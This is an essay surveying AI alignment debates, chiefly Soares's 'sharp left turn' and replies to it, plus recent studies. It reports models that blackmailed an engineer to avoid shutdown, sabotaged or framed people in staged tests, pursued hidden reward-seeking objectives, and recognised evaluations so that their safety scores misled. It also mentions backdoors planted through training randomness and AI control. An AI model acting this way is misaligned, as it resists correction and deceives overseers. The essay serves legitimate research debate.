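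Christiano's appeal to ordinary research has another limit. Engineers find checking easy partly because they can run a system and see what happens. Leike left open whether checking is still easier than generating when a program might contain a hidden attack, since nobody can safely run it to find out, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. He gave the example of a malicious AI that plants a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this trick would miss it. Checking is usually easier than generating when the author is honest, but nobody knows how much of that advantage remains when the author is cleverer than the reviewer and wants to deceive them.

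Mathematics has a check that works even in this case. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a mathematician or an AI writes out each step in a form that a small program can verify. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, what they intended, or whether any human can follow it. In the worked example's terms, the rate of false acceptance is close to zero. People still have to read the theorem's statement to make sure the program checked the claim they care about.

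An equivalent for alignment would need a precise statement of what makes an AI system aligned and a way to check a particular system against it. Nobody has such a statement. MIRI tried and failed to find one small piece of it, a formula describing an agent that accepts shutdown.

ARC is now trying to explain a network's behavior from its internal workings and then use the explanation to predict how the network will do in new situations. Researchers can compare these predictions with the results, even without the full statement. Christiano wrote that he can currently measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of math problem, but cannot work out the rate from how the model operates. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. If the approach fails, he saw a significant chance that ARC would know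 within 6 to 12 months. Because the program can fail visibly, ARC has at least part of a way to recognize progress, but it still has to show that explaining networks would make them safe.

### What tests on current models have found

Researchers can partly measure their ability to recognize problems by planting a flaw and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a group at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score well with the program that graded its answers during training, including odd quirks such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three identified the objective. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, credits interpretability tools, but the teams also searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing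 it. The team that failed could only converse with the model, without access to its internals or training data.

That result is a direct counterexample to the claim that the field cannot recognize anything, at least for this kind of flaw. It does not give a usable error rate, because one miss among four teams is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. All four teams examined the same flawed model, so the exercise did not measure how often auditors would raise a false alarm about a sound one. Point 13 is also about flaws that researchers have not thought of, which they cannot plant in an exercise like this.

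In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) caught false progress in their own work. Earlier versions of Claude had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down, and the researchers tried to train this out. They averaged the rate of misbehavior over three staged scenarios, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's average rate was 22%.

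Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, but the rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits covering a wider range of situations. The researchers called this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

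The researchers got better results by training the model instead on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This matched the improvement on the original test with about 1/28 of the data, and the resulting model also did best on the broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

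Anthropic had already trained two of its released models on temptations like those in the test. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never blackmailed anyone in the staged dilemmas, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, described a second problem with that model's scores. Sonnet 4.5 had appeared 0% misaligned on Anthropic's evaluations, but it had also become much better at noticing when someone was testing it.

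Both sides can cite this case. A leading company had a near-perfect score that meant much less than it seemed to, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Researchers then found out why through a broader audit and an examination of the model's internals, and the next models improved as a result. Christiano had said the field could learn from this kind of mistake. It could learn from this one because Sonnet 4.5 was too weak for the mistake to be fatal, and nobody has shown that researchers would catch the same mistake in time in a stronger model.

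Results from another company make it harder to say how far the better remedy generalizes. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements lasted through further training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much worse results from a similar idea. The documents' effects tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two companies used different models and documents, so the results don't contradict each other, but nobody could have predicted from the first study when the method would stop working.

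Lindsey's assessment in December 2026 was closer to OpenAI's. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also warned that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, so researchers who read a model's reasoning may catch less than they used to. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its work. Lindsey's judgment is informed, and he works at the company whose methods he was assessing. By his account, the field's ability to recognize real progress is getting weaker in one respect while researchers improve it in others.

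Experts also describe the current state of alignment very differently. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. Christiano wrote in 2026 that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. Part of the gap comes from the months between the two statements and from different uses of the word "aligned". Still, if the field were good at recognizing progress, two of its leading researchers would not disagree this much about whether current models are aligned.

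A commenter on Christiano's post was harsher. As far as the commenter could tell, all companies' models had been involved in a recent wave of cybersecurity incidents at roughly similar rates, despite large differences in how much the companies invested in alignment and how they approached it. If that is true, the methods made little difference to how often models were involved in these incidents. The commenter gave no figures, and a fair comparison would have to account for how much people use each model and for what. Such a comparison would be a better test than most benchmarks, and a company or regulator with the incident records could run it.

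Some researchers have responded by choosing work that gives them clearer feedback. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks and would measure its progress empirically. A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar shift toward work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. Both teams had in effect decided that their old way of judging progress was inadequate. They may also be choosing problems because those problems are measurable, which is the habit Yudkowsky complained about.

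### Handing the research to AI

Of everything AI companies do, their plans to automate alignment research depend most on who is right in this dispute. In July 2023, OpenAI gave a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever four years to align superintelligent AI. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan 2023) summarizes the plan as building a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at about human level, then using it to solve the rest of the problem. An AI can write far more papers than people can, so people would mainly evaluate its work. If they evaluate it badly, automation would have the same kind of effect as the tenfold funding in the worked example, but with a much larger multiplier.

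The example assumed that evaluators accept 30% of empty papers no matter who writes them. The rate could be higher for an AI trained to produce research that people approve of, because it will get better at winning approval whether or not the research is sound. If evaluators come to accept its empty papers as often as its real ones, acceptance carries no information about which are real.

A commenter on Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), an early version of the plan, objected that rewarding strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer, so evaluation is not really easier than generation here. Another commenter replied that it was very unclear how serious this problem is for alignment research. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued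 more broadly that what people get from outsourcing depends on how well they understand the problem themselves. A client who can't tell good work from bad may well receive bad work, even from a capable contractor.

Leike thought the plan could succeed even if the first AI researcher was not fully aligned or connected to the internet. Humans would discard any of its work they could not rigorously evaluate. Leike also argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human research would be in trouble too, because someone who found the solution could not convince anyone else to use it. This is a fair point about what the objection implies, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who believes human research is in that kind of trouble.

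Christiano also expected useful help from AI, but he granted that this does not remove the problem, since it is unclear why AIs would solve alignment if humans can't. In 2026 he wrote that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" optimized for short-term performance, and that people may not understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them.

The newest results are good in the parts of alignment research that have clear tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five AI researchers, running on Claude Opus 4.8, ten known failures to fix in small models, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each AI researcher read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, and saw its score. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. A separate program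 scored the methods, and another checked the AI researchers' code for shortcuts. The best-scoring methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the AI researchers had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans addressed, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the AI researchers, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and because the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. In a second comparison, which had neither problem, the AI researchers did no better when they started from a human's idea than when they chose their own.

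The AI researchers in the experiment had to improve on three to five different tests at once, and neglecting any one of them brought the total score down to zero. When Chen and colleagues let them work on a single test, the improvement did not generalize. Kutasov and colleagues had found the same thing when they trained Claude on cases like their own test. Several varied tests plus a hidden one make a reasonably good recognition function for failures that people already know how to measure.

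Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they could use a benchmark to determine whether a fix worked. They contrasted them with tasks such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where a fallible human has to judge and an AI's errors can go unnoticed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar distinction in a talk on automating alignment and singled out evaluation as the difficulty that interested him most. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the August 2026 results, called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though researchers can now measure many common failures.

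An AI that does alignment research may itself be misaligned, a further problem that human researchers mostly don't pose. Anthropic has considered whether Claude could insert bugs into code or design flawed experiments to make the next model less safe. Its evidence that current models are unlikely to do this includes its pre-release audits. But Anthropic also acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it detects an audit, and its researchers found signs of such detection in some of their simulated tests. Before people can rely on an AI to do alignment research that they cannot check themselves, they need an audit that still works when the model detects it.

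## Whether most research plans avoid the hard part of the problem

An audit that works on today's models may fail on a much more capable one. Soares expects such failures at the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities begin to work far outside its training conditions but its good behavior does not carry over. In July 2022 he reviewed the research plans he knew of and concluded that most would do nothing about this.

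### The sharp left turn

Soares took the idea from human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that left many copies of their genes, and it produced animals with hunger and a sex drive, which served genetic success well enough at the time. The apes could not have eaten or mated for the sake of their genes, because they did not know genes existed. Humans eventually learned about genes but did not start caring about genetic success. They kept the same drives and invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving. Their abilities also went far beyond what selection had prepared them for. People with machines fly faster and higher than any bird, and they reached the Moon without generations of selection for good rocket engineers.

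He expects AI to follow the same pattern because very different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to reason accurately and get things done. An AI with some of these skills will tend to acquire the rest, so Soares compares general ability to a well that a system slides into. No similar force draws an AI's goals toward the ones its developers intended, because good reasoning is useful for almost any goal. Better reasoning may even undo earlier training. For example, an AI that has learned to accept being switched off may find that this habit interferes with nearly everything else it is trying to do.

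To show how this might look to a company, Soares invented a team called OpenMind. It trains an AI in video games and simulations to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral questions. The training works, and the team concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes able to operate far outside the games. It still judges probabilities well, because accurate beliefs help it everywhere, but its training to accept shutdown no longer holds. This can happen without the AI rewriting its own code, just as humans surpassed every other animal without redesigning their brains.

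The comparison with evolution has to support both the prediction that abilities will jump and the prediction that goals will fail to keep up. Quintin Pope disputed the jump in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. In the argument he rejects, evolution slowly built a creature that learns much faster than evolution could improve it, and AI training will similarly create something inside a model that gains abilities faster than training can add them. But genes could not pass on what an ancestor had learned, so language and culture gave humans access to a large store of knowledge that no earlier animal could use. Developers train AI on that store from the start, which leaves less room for a jump of the same kind.

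Pope also replied under Soares's July post, arguing that evolution never selected human goals directly. It selected a brain that learns and a set of rewards, and each person's goals then grew out of experience. He thinks AI training resembles this individual learning more than it resembles evolution, and that individual learning offers billions of cases to learn from instead of one. In his example, someone who grew up fond of dogs would probably not wipe them out after gaining enormous power. Another commenter answered by describing a gay man in a hostile town who learns to pass as straight while he waits for the means to leave. Pressure from the town trained his behavior without changing what he wanted, which is close to the failure Soares fears.

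Christiano preferred a comparison with animal breeding. He thought humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely be both across the present range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding program carefully, he thought it might break down only far above that range. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also finds the evolution analogy poor. It sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than abilities do, and traces part of the disagreement to different expectations about how much people will supervise an AI and how much it will do on its own. It is still mostly pessimistic. Evolution happened once, under conditions quite unlike a training run, so it shows that a sharp left turn is possible but gives little evidence of how likely one is.

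### What passing the test would take

For each plan, Soares asked roughly whether complete success would let the researchers keep a highly capable AI aimed at a concept of their choosing. His example of success was an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Building it would be terrible, but he chose it because it is about the easiest version of the task. Diamond is only carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, which is easier to describe than human values. The AI also doesn't have to accept correction, which Soares considers a separate difficulty.

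Soares thinks nobody has any real idea how to give an AI the goal of making diamond. Developers could train an AI to make diamond-like things in many environments. But he expects it to pursue something else after the "sharp left turn", when its abilities generalize far beyond its training, much as humans invented birth control even though evolution had selected them for reproducing. To succeed, the developers would have to define diamond as a thing in the world, since an AI whose goal is only for its sensors to report diamond could tamper with them. The goal would also have to survive changes in the AI's understanding of physics. Commenters disagreed about how hard this is. One thought diamond would remain a natural concept after the AI discovered deeper physics, just as people went on talking about apples after the discovery of quantum mechanics.

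Another commenter tried to design the training for a simple version of the task. The AI would work with many machines, some making real diamond and others near-copies, and would be rewarded for telling them apart. This would require it to learn physics, ideally before it learned to modify itself. The commenter then got stuck on the possibility that the AI's most important gains in ability would come from thinking outside the rewards' control, which is the central difficulty in Soares's account.

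A third commenter doubted that the diamond task has to come first. A method for loading human values into an AI might depend on details of those values, in which case it wouldn't help with the diamond task. If so, a plan could fail Soares's test and still solve the problem people care about.

### The plans and the replies

In his dialogues with imagined researchers, Soares reached different verdicts on different plans:

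| Plan | What it proposes | Soares's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful AI | Train AI systems to tell the truth | Misses the problem |
| ELK | Train a second system to report what the AI knows | Assumes the problem away |
| AI services | Use many narrow systems instead of one general AI | Routes around it |
| Hubinger's regimen | Find and publish a training method that yields capable, aligned AI | Assumes it away |
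| Hebbar's argument | Train long enough on the right objective | Assumes it away |
| Interpretability | Read a network's internal workings | Useful; only a far more ambitious version would address it |
| Concept extrapolation | Teach AI to extend human categories to new situations | Mostly misses it; might add a little safety |
| Political agreements | Get companies or governments to slow down | Routes around it |
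| Natural abstractions | Find concepts that any mind would share | Attacks it |
| Garrabrant's and Kosoy's mathematics | Understand goals and reasoning in general | Attacks pieces of it |

An AI that kept answering questions truthfully after the turn would pass the test, and Soares said it would be an enormous advance. He objected that the proposal gave no reason why truthfulness should survive when other trained habits do not. He also thought truth was a harder target than diamond, because someone would have to decide which translations of an AI's alien concepts count as manipulative and what the AI can honestly leave out.

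Owen Cotton-Barratt, a truthfulness researcher, replied under Soares's post that the work had never been aimed at the hard part. He accepted that Soares could criticize him for choosing other work, but not for missing the point. He compared his approach to that of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who preferred to build up general understanding around a problem until it could be solved. He also agreed strongly that the field would be healthier if more people aimed at the central problems. Lukas Finnveden, who was the main writer of the paper's appendix on alignment, made a similar correction in a comment (*All of Lukas Finnveden's Comments + Replies*). He wrote that training an AI to be truthful is not in itself a plan for solving any central alignment problem, and that the appendix had described the work as likely to meet many of the same difficulties as alignment.

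ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the reporting problem that ARC was working on. Soares pictured a reporting system that develops alongside the main AI and exposes bad intentions so that training can remove them. He thought the sharp left turn could defeat this system in two ways. The AI's new abilities might not come from training, so there would be no training step in which to correct them. Its concepts might also become unreadable, as if someone who had scanned mammal brains throughout evolution and learned to decode the visual cortex suddenly faced an animal thinking about topology. If the reporting system became capable enough to keep up, someone would have to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn.

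Mark Xu, who worked on ELK at ARC, objected that Soares had misdescribed its aim. In a comment collected in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that nobody at ARC planned to rely on asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, because the AI might not know. ARC was content not to understand most of an AI's thinking if it could get answers to a narrow set of questions about the consequences of an action. Xu classed ELK as work on outer alignment (giving an AI a training objective that rewards what people want) and the sharp left turn as a problem of inner alignment (making the AI actually pursue that objective). He thought the outcome would be catastrophic even without a sharp left turn, because nobody yet knew how to write a safe objective for a powerful AI.

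Christiano did not fully accept this division. Replying to Xu, he said the turn matters for ELK too if it means that a reporter trained on questions humans can answer fails on questions they can't. In a longer reply to Soares, he named several ways an AI's abilities might grow outside ordinary training, such as searching internally for better strategies or reasoning about how to think better. He thought some were real problems, but none looked fatal to ELK. If developers had kept the AI aligned up to that point, it would itself be trying to improve its thinking without losing its goals. This argument answers Soares only if the earlier alignment was deep enough to shape the new thinking, and Soares expects it to be shallow.

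Soares imagined Evan Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar both expecting training to produce ability and good behavior together. The imagined Hubinger wanted to find and publish a training method that does this, reasoning that nobody would go out of their way to make their AI misaligned. Soares thought this added two steps to a problem nobody had solved. The imagined Hebbar argued that with a perfect measure of good outcomes, every training step would make the AI a little more capable and a little better aligned. Soares replied that many of the gains in ability would come from elsewhere, just as modern humans get more of their abilities from textbooks than from genes. He said he might have misunderstood Hubinger's proposal. Finnveden thought Soares had criticized the wrong proposal, because this one seemed to be about getting people to use a solution, and Hubinger had published separate proposals for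 building an aligned AI.

Soares's answer to Hebbar depends on how future AI will learn. One commenter described an AI that training adjusts only occasionally, and that thinks, learns and plans on its own for long periods in between. A sharp left turn could then happen between two adjustments. The commenter thought it more likely that the code people write would do the ongoing learning itself. The AI would then go through something like millions of small turns instead of one, such as learning that objects persist or that it is an AI running on a computer. Each would almost certainly make the AI more capable and could damage its alignment. This is less frightening in that developers would have many chances to notice damage, but they would also need to get through a great many of these changes safely.

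Soares also described a position he imagined Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo shared, in which developers train the AI with the risk of bad inner goals in mind and hope that this is enough. Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, agreed that his plans did little about a sharp left turn, and said this was mainly because he thought one unlikely and was working on the situations he did expect. He would have summarized his plan as giving human overseers as much power as possible to detect problems in what an AI does and how it reasons. He also thought strong oversight might change which kind of abilities an AI develops, so that AIs would not necessarily end up with the kind Soares expected. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. He had recently made a similar list of research directions that he did not expect to work if alignment proved hard.

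Ngo's number is more favorable to Soares than it sounds. If the turn has even a 20% chance of being real, a field with one or two percent of its people working on it is probably neglecting it, unless more people wouldn't help. Shah would not reach that conclusion, because he saw less reason to expect a turn. He wrote that he had found it hard to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky thought one so likely.

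Soares drew on real quotations and correspondence only for his verdict on concept extrapolation. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman wanted an AI's goals to update whenever its understanding of the world did. Their first benchmark used pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labeled pictures, expression and word always matched, so an AI could not know which of the two its trainers cared about. It then saw smiling faces marked "SAD" and had to recognize that its training fitted more than one goal. Soares thought that asking people about ambiguous cases was a simple tool everyone should use, but he did not see how it would help anyone aim a far more capable AI. Armstrong replied that asking people was a minor part of the method and that the main task was to generate the possible goals, since every later safeguard fails if humans could not survive any of them.

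### Plans that route around the problem

Eric Drexler proposed avoiding general AI by dividing the work among many narrow services, none of which has its own goals for the future. Soares expected the services either to be too weak to matter or to include one general enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. He also expected someone else to build a general AI while people were still trying to make the services help. He was happy for people to try a plan to raise much more intelligent humans, but he also doubted there was time for it.

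Soares associated political agreements with Andrew Critch. He thought the chance of getting the leading companies to cooperate had passed in late 2015, and he advised anyone hoping for global coordination on AI to practice on pandemics first. An agreement would provide more time, but officials would still have to tell a real solution from a false one while building a dangerous AI became cheaper every year. Soares still called sufficiently good global coordination a way to win and endorsed attempts at it. MIRI later shifted from research to campaigning for a halt, an approach he had given little chance of success.

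AI control, a more recent plan of this kind, aims to get useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Xu praised Redwood Research's work on it and guessed that researchers should eventually divide about evenly between control and alignment. One reader replied that the hard part is explaining how people would use the controlled systems to secure a worldwide moratorium or make unprecedented progress on alignment. Xu considered control one of several good tools and said he was very uncertain where the real bottlenecks lay. By Soares's standard, control leaves the central problem for later, though it could give people more time to solve it.

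### The exceptions

John Wentworth's hypothesis of natural abstractions received the warmest response. The hypothesis is that the structure of the world leads very different minds to the same concepts. If that is true and researchers understood why, they could look for a particular concept inside an AI even after the AI had rebuilt its model of the world. Soares doubted the hypothesis but thought its success would solve a large part of the problem. Michael Cohen, commenting on Soares's post, was more pessimistic. He argued that researchers would also have to know the format in which a mind stores its concepts, and that many formats might be equally natural.

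Soares gave the plan less weight in his final count because he believed nobody was spending much time on it. He imagined that Wentworth had mostly moved on to describing human values. Wentworth replied that this had come up once in a conversation, and that he spent most of his time working out how minds represent abstractions. Wentworth wanted claims he could test on existing systems and also prove for new ones. Soares had therefore undercounted work on the one plan from outside MIRI's circle that he thought might address the core difficulty.

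The other exceptions were researchers whom MIRI supported, such as Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, and Soares said little about them. He thought they had found poorly understood aspects of cognition, and that studying these would improve people's understanding of minds somewhat and so help a little with the hard part. That is an easier test than the one he set for truthful AI, where he wanted a specific reason why the trained behavior would survive the turn. He also rated current interpretability lower, though it too helps people understand minds. He might reply that basic mathematics applies to any mind, whereas a fact about current models may not.

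Soares also left out some plans, including Cohen's. Cohen said he had constructed an agent and proved that, if its designer sets one parameter high enough, it will not try to kill everyone but will still eventually at least match human intelligence. The proof assumes that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the agent considers, and the agent is far too slow to build. Cohen regarded both as ordinary computer science problems and was baffled that almost nobody discussed his work. Soares might have rejected the proposal for good reasons, but a list used to judge how much of the field avoids the problem needs to include it.

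### Arguing with imagined people

One commenter objected to the dialogues themselves and said they would be embarrassed to publish criticism of paraphrases they had made up. The commenter argued that a critic doesn't have to describe a position as well as its supporters could, but can at least quote what they published. Without quotations, readers can't tell whether the argument is about a real proposal or a stereotype.

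Soares had admitted the weakness in advance, calling the post a window into his thinking, not an attempt to prove his case. He would have liked to revise each dialogue until the person in it accepted the description, but sending out a few had already delayed the post. After a long exchange with Armstrong and Gorman, he concluded that doing this for everyone would not be worth the time. He hoped commenters would correct his mistakes.

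Xu, Wentworth, Finnveden and Armstrong all said Soares had misdescribed the work in some way. Yet the replies often supported his broader observation that plans avoid the hard part of the problem. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden said that truthful AI was not an attempt on the central problem, Xu said that ELK was not meant for the sharp left turn, and Shah said that his own plans mostly ignored it. Soares could therefore be wrong about the details of a plan and still be right that it had no answer to the sharp left turn. The researchers mainly disputed his view that a plan needed to have one.

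### "Death by problem not assailed"

Soares predicts "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem that is too hard. He compares alignment to sciences humanity has already mastered. He says minds may be more complicated than physics, but people can observe their own minds from the inside, which they can't do with atoms. Soares also thinks the hard part is mostly technical. He worries less about choosing the right goal for an AI than about how to give it whatever goal people choose, since they could start with a limited one and leave the larger moral questions for later.

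Soares doubted each research agenda but wanted a hundred independent ones, because one of many unlikely plans may well succeed. If each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5% with five plans and about 63% with a hundred. Soares counted only three to six people doing MIRI-style work, or one to two percent of the roughly 300 technical researchers in 2022. The calculation holds only if the plans fail for different reasons. If all hundred need decades that the field doesn't have, the last ninety-five add very little. Soares's own estimate that MIRI-style research would take about a century suggests that lack of time is a shared cause of failure.

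Calling the problem "normally hard" also assumes ordinary conditions, in which scientists usually master a subject by working with it for a long time and making mistakes. Soares thinks people must understand general intelligence before they have much experience with it, because he expects an accident to kill everyone within a few years of its arrival. He says this alone does not destroy his hope. But having no safe chance to practice makes a normally hard problem harder to survive, which further narrows his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

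### What 2025 and 2026 add

Nobody has observed a sharp left turn in Soares's sense, which requires an AI that can more or less threaten the whole world by itself. Its absence so far is only limited evidence against the idea. Soares wrote in 2022 that AI systems would do better on various measures of alignment before the turn, giving people a false sense of security. He said he would not count success at answering moral questions against his view, partly so that he could point back to the prediction later. He acknowledged that skeptics would probably stay skeptical until it was too late, and called this feature of his model inconvenient.

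Critics see unfalsifiability as a serious defect, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the charge in the title of their essay on Yudkowsky and Soares, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The charge doesn't quite fit the 2022 text, because Soares named two things that could change his mind: a better technical understanding of intelligence, and AI passing certain thresholds of ability without a "sharp left turn". He did not specify the thresholds, though, and only hoped to recognize them when he saw them.

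A rough calculation shows how much such thresholds could matter. Suppose the turn, if it comes, is equally likely at any of five successive levels of ability, and AI passes the first two safely. Someone who, like Ngo, first put the chance of the turn at 20% should then lower it to about 13%, while someone who started at 90% should lower it only to about 84%. The two would still disagree about nearly everything that depends on whether the turn is coming.

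AI has passed some levels of capability at which the sharp left turn could plausibly have come. The AI research agents that Chen and colleagues tested improved their methods over many hours without anyone retraining them, a small example of gains made outside training. Nothing like a sharp left turn accompanied this. But Soares never said at what level the turn would come, so his supporters can place it higher without contradicting him.

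Recent results support a weaker claim, that good behavior often generalizes worse than ability. Lindsey's assessment fits this claim, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect scores gave the kind of false reassurance Soares had predicted. But the effects of Kutasov and colleagues' advice training carried over to quite different situations, which would be surprising if alignment were shallow. None of these systems had gone through the sharp left turn, so if Soares doesn't count their successes as evidence against him, he can't count their failures as strong confirmation.

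Shah's view had changed little by December 2025, when he was leading Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely, and that he expected people to see the problems coming. He acknowledged some risk that safeguards would fail to generalize when AI first became able to take over. But he thought researchers could already work on the underlying problems, such as overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and get better at them. Wiblin pressed him on whether success with current models is much evidence about superhuman ones.

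*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* gives a reason to doubt that a theory based on weak AI systems will hold for a superintelligent one. Newton's mechanics passed a great many tests and still failed at very high energies. Scientists normally learn from such failures and build a better theory. The first theory of how AI systems think will come from weak systems, and people may have no chance to revise it if it fails on a superintelligent one. This is a fair warning about the step to superintelligence, but Newton's theory worked extremely well across a wide range of conditions before it failed.

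### Interpretability's retreat from its largest goal

Of the popular research areas in 2022, interpretability had the best chance of meeting Soares's standard. Soares thought it would solve the hard part only if the tools still worked on difficult concepts after the turn, if the AI's design happened to make it easy to aim, and if people understood it well enough to aim it. He was skeptical of all three. He expected interpretability mostly to make some other plan more effective, and thought researchers weren't ambitious enough to achieve more. In a comment on Soares's post, MIRI's Rob Bensinger explained the worry by comparing today's models to chimpanzees. He thought that perfect knowledge of a chimpanzee's reasoning would be valuable, but that researchers were not close to it and would have little time to understand the AI equivalent of a human once it existed.

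Wentworth said a more ambitious program would need tools that kept working when developers changed a model's design or the model changed its own concepts. The tools would also have to reliably connect structures in the network to things people understand, and researchers would need a guarantee that no dangerous thinking was happening where the tools did not look. He added that understanding a hundred parts separately does not mean understanding them together. If it did, neural networks would already be transparent, since each neuron is simple.

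The two best-known company teams have moved away from that ambition, Google DeepMind's with its pragmatic turn in 2025 and Anthropic's with a similar shift a year later. Neel Nanda, whose case for interpretability Soares had discussed in 2022, made the turn with his DeepMind team. A tool that catches a deceptive model next year could be very valuable, especially if Shah is right that researchers can keep improving their methods as AI advances. But it would meet Soares's standard only if it also worked on an AI that had changed far more than current ones do.

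This makes Soares's description of the field more accurate than it was in 2022, but it also complicates his explanation, which was lack of effort. DeepMind's team had put effort into the ambitious version before turning away from it, which suggests that the hard part is difficult as well as neglected. ARC's current attempt to explain networks from the inside is still ambitious. If it worked reliably for very capable systems, it would come much closer to passing Soares's test than the version of ELK he criticized.

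## How to choose a research problem when the hard part cannot yet be stated

In the comments under Soares's July 2022 post, Christiano and Wentworth argued about how to handle a difficulty that some researchers sense but nobody can describe precisely. They disagreed about research taste, meaning how to judge which problems are worth working on before there are results. Christiano wanted to work on failures he could describe step by step. Wentworth thought describing the failure properly might be most of the work.

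### Christiano's failure stories

Christiano had explained his method in an essay the year before. He wanted a training method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of the AI ending up deliberately deceiving people and resisting correction. He alternated between proposing a method and inventing a story in which it failed. He counted a story as plausible until someone showed that it wasn't, so a method had to survive even unlikely cases. Computer scientists do something similar when they look for the input that makes an algorithm run slowest.

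The essay goes through three rounds of this. In the first, an AI predicts what its cameras would show if it carried out a plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan they would rate highest. This fails if the AI understands the world better than the raters, because it could find a plan that hacks the cameras and produces a video more attractive than any real future. To fix this, Christiano proposed training AI assistants to point out consequences the raters missed. But the main AI may have formed its model of the world through a search too large to divide among assistants. It would then know about events off camera that no assistant could uncover.

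The third proposal was to search only for models of the world that people, with help, can understand and use to predict the videos themselves. Christiano imagined that the best such model simulates individual atoms. Adding an account of how the atoms relate to things people care about would make the model longer without improving its predictions, so the search would leave it out. He then noticed that this was impossible, because a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that contains it. But a model built from simpler, alien concepts would cause the same trouble, and ELK, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, is largely about that trouble.

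In 2021 Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment method with no plausible story of how it would fail. If he failed, he hoped to find a simple case in which misalignment looks inevitable, which he would also have counted as a success. He thought there might be an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments would matter, so he wanted others to run experiments at the same time.

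### Why he would not work on the sharp left turn

The sharp left turn was not yet a research problem by this standard. Christiano told Soares that talk of AI sliding into a "capabilities well" would help only once someone described what the AI is computing at that point, how this differs from ordinary training, and why particular alignment methods stop working. He would have taken the idea seriously if researchers had examined many promising plans, found that each one failed, and then proposed the turn to explain what the failures had in common. But the plans of 2022 failed in more basic ways, and he knew of none that survived all the problems people could already describe but failed because of a sharp left turn.

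Soares started with the sharp left turn and asked whether each of about ten plans would survive it. He found a similar fault in most of them, which makes his post look like the survey Christiano was asking for. But he did not derive the turn from the plans' failures, and Christiano did not think he claimed to.

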